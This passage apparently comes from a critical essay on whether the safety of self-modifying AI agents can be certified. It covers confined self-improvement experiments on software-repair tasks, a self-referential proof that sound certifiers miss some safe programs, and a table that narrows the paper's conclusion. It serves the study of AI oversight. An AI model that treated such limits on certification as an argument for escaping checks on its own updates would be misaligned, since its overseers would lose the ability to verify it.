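Gumbau Mezquita considers one exception. If designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, he writes, the impossibility "simply does not apply", though the system loses some capacity to improve. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which limits lasting certification to systems that have stopped evolving.

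Engineers can measure how much capacity a system loses. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent whose underlying model never changes. Only a small add-on and the surrounding software can change, and each change has to pass a statistical test with a fixed error budget. On 52 software-repair tasks, these mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. The choice of underlying model made more difference, and the tests could select only among things that model could already do. The experiment measured skill at repairing software rather than safety, so it shows what confined self-improvement can gain but not how safe it would be.

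### The claim that survives

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states the static limit more exactly. Somebody could in principle prove that a single agent is safe, but every certification method fails to approve some safe agent.

A variant of Panigrahy and Sharan's argument about accurate systems proves this for the property "always outputs 0 or 1". Given a method that never issues a false certificate, we can write a program g that, on input n, runs the method on g's own text for n steps, then outputs 2 if the method has certified g and 0 if it hasn't. A certificate for g would be false, because g would then output 2 on large enough inputs. So the method never certifies g, which means g always outputs 0 and is safe.

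Together with the weaker corollary, this gives the strongest claim the argument supports. Every sound certification method fails to certify some safe program, and for some update rules no algorithm can predict, for every program known to be safe, whether its next version will also be safe. A certificate for one version therefore doesn't automatically cover the next. Somebody has to check each new version, or prove that the update rule preserves safety for the system in question.

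The form for writing down a claim shows how far this is from the paper's conclusion:

| | The paper's conclusion | The claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Any AGI that can run every program and keeps modifying itself | All programs in a Turing-complete language; for the second part, programs with certain update rules |
| Task and inputs | Certify that one such system is safe and will stay safe | Certify every safe program; predict the next version of every program known to be safe |
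| Success | A lasting certificate, issued by an algorithm | No false certificates and no safe program missed; a correct prediction every time |
| Time, memory and error | A feasible amount of computation and no errors | Unlimited time and memory, and no errors |
| Kind of impossibility | Presented as mathematical, but at most practical: nobody knows how to do it | Mathematical |
| Observation that would count against it | A general, self-modifying system with a proof that every version meets its safety specification | None, unless a proof contains an error |
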